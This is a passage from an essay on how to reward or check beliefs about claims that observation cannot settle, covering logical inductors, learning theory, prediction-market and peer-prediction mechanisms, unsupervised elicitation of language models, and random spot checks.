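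In 2013 Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that any computable remedy has a high price. Their result concerns two kinds of statement. A Π₁ statement has the form "for every x, ψ(x)", where a computer can check each ψ(x). A Π₂ statement has the form "for every x there is a y such that ψ(x, y)". For example, "this program runs forever on input 7" is Π₁, and "this program halts on every input" is Π₂. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014), becoming certain of true Π₁ statements from their instances, together with some plausible coherence properties, "necessarily implies arbitrarily low limiting probabilities" for some short true Π₂ statements. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

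The conflict comes from the limits of computation. Suppose a computable reasoner's probability for every true Π₁ statement goes to 1. If a program runs forever on input 7, the reasoner's probability for that goes to 1, so its probability that the program halts on every input goes to 0. The same holds for every program that runs forever on some input.

For some programs that do halt on every input, this probability must have a limit below 10%. If the limit were at least 10% for all of them, we could sort all programs by answering "yes" on any day when the probability was above 5% and "no" on other days. Each answer would change only finitely often and would end up right. But no program that revises its answers in this way, like those Putnam and Gold studied, can decide whether every program halts on every input, although some can decide whether a program halts on one given input. The same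 argument works for any positive threshold.

Such a reasoner becomes certain of the simpler laws by nearly rejecting some truths of the next kind. Garrabrant and colleagues add that a computable reasoner whose limiting beliefs are fully coherent can't become certain of every true Π₁ law. Their algorithm is computable and its limiting beliefs are coherent, so it must remain unsure of some true Π₁ laws however many instances it has seen.

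Giving up computability leads to a different problem. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that a coherent probability for arithmetic that also meets the Gaifman condition must give 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one, which leaves no uncertainty about arithmetic. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic can define such a probability, so a program can't approach it in the limit. However, *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) proves that a reasoner must meet the Gaifman condition to be able to confirm every universal hypothesis in a broad class from its instances.

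Without the condition, Mercier and colleagues can construct coherent probabilities that a program's estimates converge to in the limit, as a logical inductor's prices do. They consider these probabilities of little use, because no one can tell at any finite step even whether the current estimate is too high or too low. This objection seems right for independent sentences, but when the deductive process settles sentences, people can at least compare the daily prices with the verdicts as they arrive.

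### How far observation can settle a claim

Many empirical claims are also about all times or all cases. Formal learning theory, which the philosopher Kevin Kelly did much to develop, classifies claims by what an ideal observer could find out from an endless stream of data.

| Class | Example | What an ideal observer can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | Bob will die | Certainty if the claim is true |
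| Refutable | Bob is immortal | Certainty if the claim is false |
| Decidable in the limit | The volcano will erupt exactly once more | The right answer after finitely many changes of mind, without knowing that it is final |
| None of these | The star will flare infinitely often | No method is right for every possible sequence of flares |

A claim that is both verifiable and refutable, such as "it will rain in Paris tomorrow", gets a definite answer whether it is true or false. Most questions on forecasting platforms are like this because they have a deadline.

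For the volcano, the observer answers "no" until the next eruption, "yes" after it, and "no" permanently if there is another. The answer changes at most twice, but an observer who has seen one eruption can never rule out a second.

No method works for the star, because an opponent who controlled it could make any observer fail. On each day when the observer answers "infinitely often", the opponent would keep the star dark, and on each day when the observer answers "only finitely often", the opponent would make it flare. An observer who settled on either answer would be wrong, and one who never settled would also fail.

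Bayesians can reply to this argument with a theorem that Joseph Doob proved in 1953, which Gong et al. (2021) discuss. As data come in, a Bayesian's probability for a hypothesis converges to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false, except on a set of data sequences to which the Bayesian gives probability 0. A Bayesian can therefore be sure of eventually getting the star right, and can dismiss the opponent's sequence as one that won't occur. But this certainty depends on the Bayesian's own starting probabilities. Anyone who doubts them has no reason to ignore the exceptional set, and the learning theorist wants a method that works without assuming those probabilities are right.

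A market can handle the first two classes fairly easily. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe a share in "Bob will die" that pays a dollar when Bob dies, and a share in "Bob is immortal" that pays a dollar immediately, which the holder must return if Bob dies. More complex claims are harder to handle this way. For statements that alternate four times between "for every" and "there is", no program can calculate daily payouts that converge to a dollar for every true statement and to zero for every false one.

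If Bob dies, a logical inductor whose list records the relevant observations will end up certain of "Bob will die". If he lives forever and nothing else on the list rules out his death, the price of that claim has a positive limit, as does the price of the claim that the program halts when it never does.

Other claims concern something that no future data will reveal. Suppose a patient who was alone one morning in 1926 either took a pill or threw it into the fire, and no record or trace of the choice remains. Both histories lead to the same data from now on, so no method can tell them apart, even in the limit. Someone watching at the time could have settled the question, so a claim can become undecidable as evidence disappears.

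Nobody can directly observe an untested counterfactual, such as what would have happened to the power grid under plan B. Experiments come close for groups, since a randomized trial can show how many more patients recover with a drug than without it. But it can't show whether a particular patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered anyway. Doob's theorem doesn't help with such claims, or with the lost pill, because it covers only hypotheses that the complete data would settle.

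### Whether truth can outrun inquiry

In 1878 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce defined truth as the opinion on which all investigators are fated to agree in the end. If this is right, there is no truth about a claim that inquiry could never settle. Logical inductors show why the definition has to require agreement, since investigators can each reach a final opinion and still differ. Each inductor's price for the unmentioned claim A converges, but one converges to 25 cents or less and another to 75 cents or more.

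The lost pill is a standard kind of objection to Peirce. He considered forgotten facts of history, and replied that we can't know that a question would stay unanswered however long people investigated it. This is a good reply for many historical questions, since new techniques do recover evidence that looked lost. It doesn't cover a fact that left no trace, because investigators would have nothing to work on. A defender could say that investigators would have agreed if one of them had been in the room, but that makes the truth about the pill depend on an untested counterfactual, which is no easier to settle.

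The verificationists of the 1920s and 1930s, many of them in the Vienna Circle, went further and tied meaning to observation. In its strictest form, their principle makes a factual claim meaningless unless observations could conclusively verify it. This excludes scientific laws, which no finite number of observations can verify, so A. J. Ayer and others required only that some observation be relevant to the claim. If we count only observations that are still possible, "the patient took the pill" was meaningful in 1926 and became meaningless when the last trace vanished, which is hard to believe. If we also count observations that someone could have made, the claim stays meaningful, but no one can now find out whether it is true.

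Suppose a share in a claim pays a dollar only if someone establishes the claim. If no one ever establishes whether the patient took the pill, shares in "the patient took the pill" and in its negation should both cost nothing. But a logical inductor's limiting prices for the two add up to a dollar, because every world in the framework makes each sentence either true or false. The framework therefore assumes that each claim has an answer, even if no one ever establishes it.

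Mercier and colleagues describe a more practical view, that inductive logic exists only to help us reason about things we will come across. Someone who holds it could stop assigning probabilities to claims that are never settled. But a court may have to decide what happened in an empty room, and a country that wants to learn from its choice of power grid has to compare that grid with what the alternative would have done.

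Realists hold that the patient either took the pill or didn't, whether or not anyone can ever know. On this view, if the patient did take it, a forecast of 90% is more accurate than one of 10%, even though nobody can score either. The realist still has to explain what could make 90% reasonable. If nurses watched 100 similar patients and 90 took their pills, that gives some support for 90%, but only on the assumption that patients behave the same way when they are alone. No observation of watched patients can test that assumption.

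Realism is most convincing for the program that runs forever and for the lost pill, since in both cases the fact doesn't depend on our finding it. It is less convincing for counterfactuals. If nobody tossed a coin at noon, there may be no fact about how it would have landed, only a 50% chance of heads. The blackouts under plan B would have depended on thousands of chance events that never happened, so a forecaster who gives plan B a 60% chance of having fewer blackouts may not be missing any fact.

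## Substitutes for settlement when no outcome will arrive

People can still be asked for a probability when nobody will ever learn the outcome, such as how many blackouts plan B would have caused or whether the patient took the lost pill. It is hard to reward good answers without a known outcome to check them against, so most proposals compare each answer with other people's answers.

In the simplest scheme, a market closes on some date and each share pays the closing price. Suppose everyone expects that price to be 90 cents. Buying below 90 cents or selling above it then looks profitable, so the price moves to 90 cents and stays there. A price of 10 cents would be just as stable if everyone expected it. A trader who can show that the claim is false makes no money from this unless other traders react before the close. Traders in a logical inductor also profit by reselling, but there the deductive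 process eventually determines what a theorem's shares will sell for.

*Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes a play-money market in which a random draw picks the winning side, with the final price as the probability that "yes" wins. If the final price is 90 cents, "yes" wins 90% of the time, so a "yes" share is worth 90 cents on average whatever the facts are. The paper argues that it is easy to get participants to share what they know in a chat and trade as if the truth would decide the winner. They might do so, but the payments don't rule out a price that stays constant regardless of the facts.

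Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews two experiments with markets of this general kind. In 2020 Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij had people estimate the share of black balls in an urn from their own draws and the market price. Markets that paid the closing price were as accurate as markets that paid according to the actual share. But many participants failed a comprehension check, so they may not have noticed the difference. In 2012 Christian Slamka and colleagues tried three designs on 78 people. All three did slightly worse than an ordinary market, and none beat chance on yes-or-no questions.

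### Paying traders by the last report

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, try to make honesty pay. Traders arrive one at a time, see all earlier reports, add some private information and state a probability. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last k traders get a flat fee. Each earlier trader's payment depends on whether they moved the market towards the final report. If a trader changes the probability from q′ to q and the final report is r, the payment is

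r × ln(q / q′) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − q′)).

Moving the market from 50% to 80% earns 0.33 if the final report is 90% and loses 0.64 if it is 20%.

The final trader has seen the most reports, so their forecast is used in place of the truth. An early trader might try to mislead later ones, but this becomes less effective as more independent information arrives in between. Suppose each trader has a private clue that points the right way 70% of the time. By the paper's bound, 45 later clues are enough that even a trader who lies can expect the final forecast to be within one percentage point of their real belief. If the clues are right 60% of the time, it takes 149.

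With enough later traders, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that all traders are perfect Bayesians with the same starting beliefs, and that their clues are independent given the truth. If all 45 later traders read the same mistaken newspaper, having so many of them doesn't correct the mistake, just as adding judges doesn't help if they share a blind spot.

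The constant price also remains an equilibrium. If everyone expects all the others to report 90% regardless of what they know, reporting 90% is the best reply. The design makes this unattractive, because a trader who repeats the previous report earns nothing. But in another equilibrium all traders report the opposite of what they believe, and this pays exactly as much as honesty if the market opened at 50%. Srinivasan and colleagues consider such equilibria less plausible, which seems fair as long as "yes" and "no" have their usual meanings. They leave experiments to future work. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) adds the worries that traders may care about the outcome for other reasons and that the last trader has a great deal of power.

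### Predicting what a peer will say

Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, treats each person's answer as a forecast of someone else's. Suppose half of the papers submitted to a journal are good, and each reviewer forms the right impression 80% of the time. A second reviewer will then like a paper with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% if the first liked it, and 32% if the first disliked it. The journal converts the first reviewer's report of "good" into a 68% forecast that the second will say "good", and a report of "bad" into a 32% forecast. It pays the first reviewer 1 dollar minus the forecast's Brier score.

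The table gives the expected payment, in dollars, to a reviewer who liked the paper.

| What the other reviewer does | Payment for saying "good" | Payment for saying "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Always says "good" | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Always says the opposite of what they think | 0.65 | 0.78 |

If one reviewer is honest, the other earns the most by being honest too. But if both always say "good", each gets 90 cents instead of the 78 they would get if both were honest, and neither has to do the reading. The last row shows that two reviewers who both reverse their verdicts get the same 78 cents as honest ones. The journal also has to know the figures of 68% and 32% in advance.

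The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, removes the need for that knowledge by asking people for their own answer and for the share of people they expect to give each answer. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares, so an answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

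In a large group of honest reviewers, 80% will like a good paper. Those who like it predict that 68% of reviewers will answer "good", and the rest predict 32%, so the geometric mean of the predictions is about 58%. Reviewers who answer "good" score ln(0.80/0.58), or about 0.31, and those who answer "bad" score −0.62. For a bad paper, the two scores swap. Someone who liked the paper thinks it is good with probability 80%, so they expect to score 0.13 by answering "good" and −0.43 by answering "bad".

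Here too, everyone could say "good" and predict that everyone else will, and all of them would then score zero. If the two scores have equal weight, an honest group also averages zero, so reading the papers doesn't raise the group's average score.

People do find such equilibria. In a 2014 experiment that Lehmann describes, online workers played a simple peer-prediction game repeatedly and soon coordinated on false reports that paid more. Workers on flat pay were more honest. The experiment made cheating easy by displaying the possible earnings, and it favored flat pay because honesty took no effort.

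The truth serum has a better record, but most studies didn't explain the formula to participants and only told them that honest answers would earn the most. In one, people who faced no real donation said they would give away 77% of their earnings, while people who had to pay gave 44%. A third group, who also faced no real donation but were given the assurance about honesty, said 47%. The assurance might have worked equally well with no formula behind it. Lehmann reviews more than 25 mechanisms and finds the evidence too weak to recommend any of them for practical use yet.

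One of the most encouraging results still depends indirectly on real outcomes. In 2021 Ezra Karger and colleagues had 1,284 people make ten forecasts each. Those whose pay depended on matching a team of proven forecasters did almost as well as those whose pay depended on what happened, and better than those on flat pay. The proven forecasters had earned their reputation on resolved questions, and the researchers scored them against outcomes in this study too.

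Later designs try to make honesty the most profitable equilibrium by comparing reports on many items and paying only for agreement beyond what chance would produce. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that no design can guarantee this using only the reports, without advance knowledge of how the reviewers' impressions are distributed. For example, students who grade one another's essays could all base their grades on length. Length is quick to see and the same for everyone, so these grades would agree more closely than honest ones. The payment formula cannot distinguish agreement about length from agreement about quality.

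### Breaking a claim into parts that someone can check

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh replace a claim that no observation can settle with a game that ends in one that an observation or computation can. Take "for every number there is a larger prime". An opponent names a number, say 1,000, the holder of the share answers with 1,009, and a short computation confirms that 1,009 is prime. The holder wins a dollar. In general, the opponent chooses wherever the claim says "for every", and the holder chooses wherever it says "there is". (Each may name a finite set of numbers instead of just one.)

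They prove that the price goes to a dollar if some program can win the holder's side against every program on the other side. This rules out a constant price of 90 cents for such a claim, because a trader could keep buying shares and winning the games. But some true claims have no such program. One example is the claim that for every computer program there is a number of steps after which, if it hasn't stopped, it never will. To win this game, the holder would have to name that number for whatever program the opponent chose, and a program that could always do so would solve the halting problem. The price of a claim like this still converges, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the limit reflects whether the claim is true.

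The game also has to end in a fact that we eventually observe, and "Bob committed the crime" may never lead to one. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest that such claims are useful because they correlate with claims we can check, such as whether office supplies go missing after someone hires Bob. They leave open how a market should settle bets on the uncheckable claims.

Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, have traders supply the checkable parts. Their main example is which of two language models is better at some task. Traders can bet, submit test questions with answers, or do both. Once there are K questions, the market computes the share that each model got right, θ₁ and θ₂, and picks the first model as the winner with probability

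e^(θ₁/τ) / (e^(θ₁/τ) + e^(θ₂/τ)).

The parameter τ controls how random the choice between models is. If τ is 0.1 and the first model leads by ten percentage points, that model wins 73% of the time. If τ is 0.02, it wins 99% of the time. The randomness weakens the incentive to hide unfavorable questions. If the models are level and a trader can create a two-point gap by holding some questions back, the favored model's chance rises from 50% to 55% when τ is 0.1, but to 73% when τ is 0.02. A market that is hard to manipulate therefore also picks the worse model fairly often.

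The price now depends on evidence that outsiders can inspect, which is an advance on a market that pays its own closing price. But the submitted answers still need a checker. Hossain and colleagues propose a language model as the default, and traders who disagree can put up money to dispute its decisions. Somebody also has to decide that these questions represent the task, and that claim is another bridging statement.

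### Other reasoners' judgements as evidence

Demski proposes dropping the sharp division between forecasts and the evidence that settles them. We can think of a deductive process as a trader with unlimited money that buys any share in a proved sentence for less than a dollar and never reverses its position. Other participants could play the same role with limited money and less certainty. A historian who thinks the patient probably took the pill might spend up to $100 buying shares whenever they cost less than 60 cents. These purchases reward traders who bought at 40 cents, so they serve as evidence about those traders' forecasts. They are also a forecast, and they lose money if later judges push the price down. Demski uses *judgement* for anything that can serve as both forecast and evidence.

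This suits subjects such as philosophy, where an intuition is some evidence but an argument can overturn it. It also avoids the damage a false entry does on a permanent list, because a judge with $100 can lose that money. Giving judges unlimited money is safe only if they never reverse themselves and no two of them ever disagree about the same claim.

The scheme doesn't specify who should get how much money. If no final judge ever arrives, two communities that start with different intuitions could each reach a stable and coherent view, much as two logical inductors can for an independent sentence.

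### Consistency as a guide to truth in language models

Language models allow a direct test of how far consistency can go, because researchers can hide the right answers during training and use them afterwards to measure the result. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues introduced *contrast-consistent search*, or CCS. They give a model the same question once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and record its internal activations each time. A simple probe converts the two recordings into probabilities, p₊ and p₋, and training adjusts the probe to minimize

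(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from answering 50% to everything.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues objected in 2023 that many features other than truth pass this test. A probe that answers "yes" with certainty to every question that mentions an animal and "no" to all the rest would get a perfect score. So would any good probe with its answers reversed. Researchers therefore report whichever version is more accurate, and they need at least some right answers to choose it.

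*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) adds a stronger requirement, *mutual predictability*. A set of labels scores well if the model assigns each label a high probability when shown all the other labeled examples. The search starts with about eight randomly labeled examples. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, and repairs contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both marked true. It keeps changes that improve the total score, and occasionally ones that don't, to avoid getting stuck. The researchers then train the model on the labels it has produced.

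| Task | CCS | Mutual predictability | Training on GPT-4o's labels | Training on reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution correct? | 67% | 77% | 75% | 78% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 63% | 91% | 82% | 92% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53% | 68% | 65% | 66% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | – | 80% | 77% | 81% |

The reference labels are the correct answers except in the third row, where they are the opinions of single human annotators. The untrained models often did no better than chance on the first three tasks. People asked to do the fourth were right 60% of the time, so here the method drew out an ability that human labels would have hidden. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet as an assistant. On average, this assistant matched one trained with high-quality human labels,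 though it did worse on mathematics and code.

The method's accuracy was no better than guessing when the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun. The model had no basis for connecting "better" with the sun. Mutual predictability finds concepts that the model already has and associates with the question.

A small example in the paper shows how the method avoids the mirror image, in which every label is flipped. It uses four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests. The labels false, true, false, true are consistent, and so are true, false, true, false. The model assigns the first set a higher probability because it was trained on a large amount of human writing, in which people usually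 use "harmless" in its ordinary sense. Those writers had observed the world, checked calculations and corrected one another, so the model had already learned from the results of many settlements before the search began.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It shows that several such methods maximize, at least approximately, the probability the pretrained model assigns to a whole set of answers. It calls this step unsupervised but the full training process semi-supervised. The Llama models' training text may also have included the benchmark answers. Wen and colleagues can't rule this out, although they note that the data for the Claude assistant were new. Correct answers also affected the choice of method, since they were needed to show that mutual predictability worked better than CCS.

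Two studies from 2026 suggest that the method may find something other than truth. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used it to predict how particular groups of people answer surveys. The method's labels worked as well as real survey answers (71.7% against 71.2% on one set of questions and 81.9% against 81.0% on another), and better than equally accurate labels that were less coherent. But they brought no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia, and made predictions for Brazil worse. The method can therefore recover a group's opinions as readily as facts, depending on what the question brings to mind.

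*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested such methods on harder data. Conspicuous features unrelated to truth led to wrong answers from all the prompting and probing methods it studied, which supports Farquhar's objection. Some also did badly when most of the claims had the same answer, and they often gave overconfident answers to moral questions. Combining several predictors helped only partly. The paper concludes that earlier tests probably made these methods look better than they are, and warns that without labels people might not notice a failure.

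### Checking a random few

Often someone can check a few claims but not all of them. Gao and colleagues' remedy for essay grading is to have a teaching assistant grade a random few. A student whose essay comes up gets a reward for matching the assistant's grade, and a flat payment for every other essay. Suppose a match pays $10, a careful student matches 80% of the time, a student who looks only at length matches 50% of the time, and careful reading costs the student a dollar's worth of effort. If the assistant checks a share p of the essays, careful reading brings in an extra

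p × $10 × (0.8 − 0.5) = $3 × p,

so it is worthwhile once the assistant checks a third of them. If a match pays $100, checking one essay in 30 is enough. The student does best to read carefully whatever the other students do, so agreeing to grade by length no longer pays.

Adding peer prediction can increase the number of checks needed. Suppose the unchecked essays pay $2 when two students agree, instead of a flat amount. If the other students all grade by length, a careful student agrees with them only half the time and earns a dollar less per unchecked essay, on average, than by grading by length too. The assistant must now check half of the essays to make careful reading worthwhile. Gao and colleagues prove that, for all the designs of this kind they examined, making honesty the best equilibrium for everyone takes at least as many checks as the flat payment does.

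Xu, Zhang and colleagues dispute the general lesson in *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024). They cite simulations in which workers choose how hard to work and earn prizes by rank. In these simulations, some peer-prediction scores motivated effort about as well as random checks of 20% of the tasks. But Xu and colleagues assume that workers honestly report whatever they see, which rules out the agreement to grade by length. Peer prediction may therefore help where workers might be lazy but can't easily coordinate.

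The same idea works for probabilities. A proper score stays proper when multiplied by a constant, so a forecaster who knows that someone will score a random 5% of the forecasts still does best by reporting all of them honestly. The incentive is weaker, because saying 90% when you believe 70% now worsens your expected score by 0.002 instead of 0.04, but the organizer can offset this by paying 20 times as much. Lehmann's example is forecasting whether ten studies would replicate when researchers can afford to repeat only one.

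Traders' expectation of a check can be enough to make prices informative, even if the traders are paid before the check happens. Eskil Forsell and colleagues ran a market on the results of psychology replications. The replications took much longer than planned, so the researchers paid the traders according to the final prices, and no trader objected. Those prices correctly predicted 75% of the results. The traders had believed that the replications would determine their payouts, so this isn't evidence for markets that pay their own closing price.

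A market can use spot checks if it refunds every bet on a claim that nobody checks. Otherwise, traders' money would be tied up forever in most of the claims. With refunds, the price becomes the probability that the claim is true *given that someone checks it*. This equals the ordinary probability only if the choice of what to check is unrelated to the answers. If checkers prefer easy claims, or claims they expect to confirm, the prices of other claims can be badly wrong.

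Random checks also supply the error rate that the formula for noisy reports needs. If ten out of 100 randomly chosen verdicts are wrong, the error rate for the whole set is probably between about 5% and 17%. This rate doesn't show which of the unchecked verdicts are wrong.

This works only if forecasters don't know which claims will be checked. A student who learns that the assistant never checks the grades on Latin essays can grade those by length. Forecasters can likewise tell that claims about the lost pill and the blackouts under plan B can't be checked. Spot checks on other claims can still show how accurate a forecaster usually is, and a habit of honest forecasting may carry over. But forecasters' payment doesn't depend on their answer about the pill, so they lose nothing by treating such claims differently.
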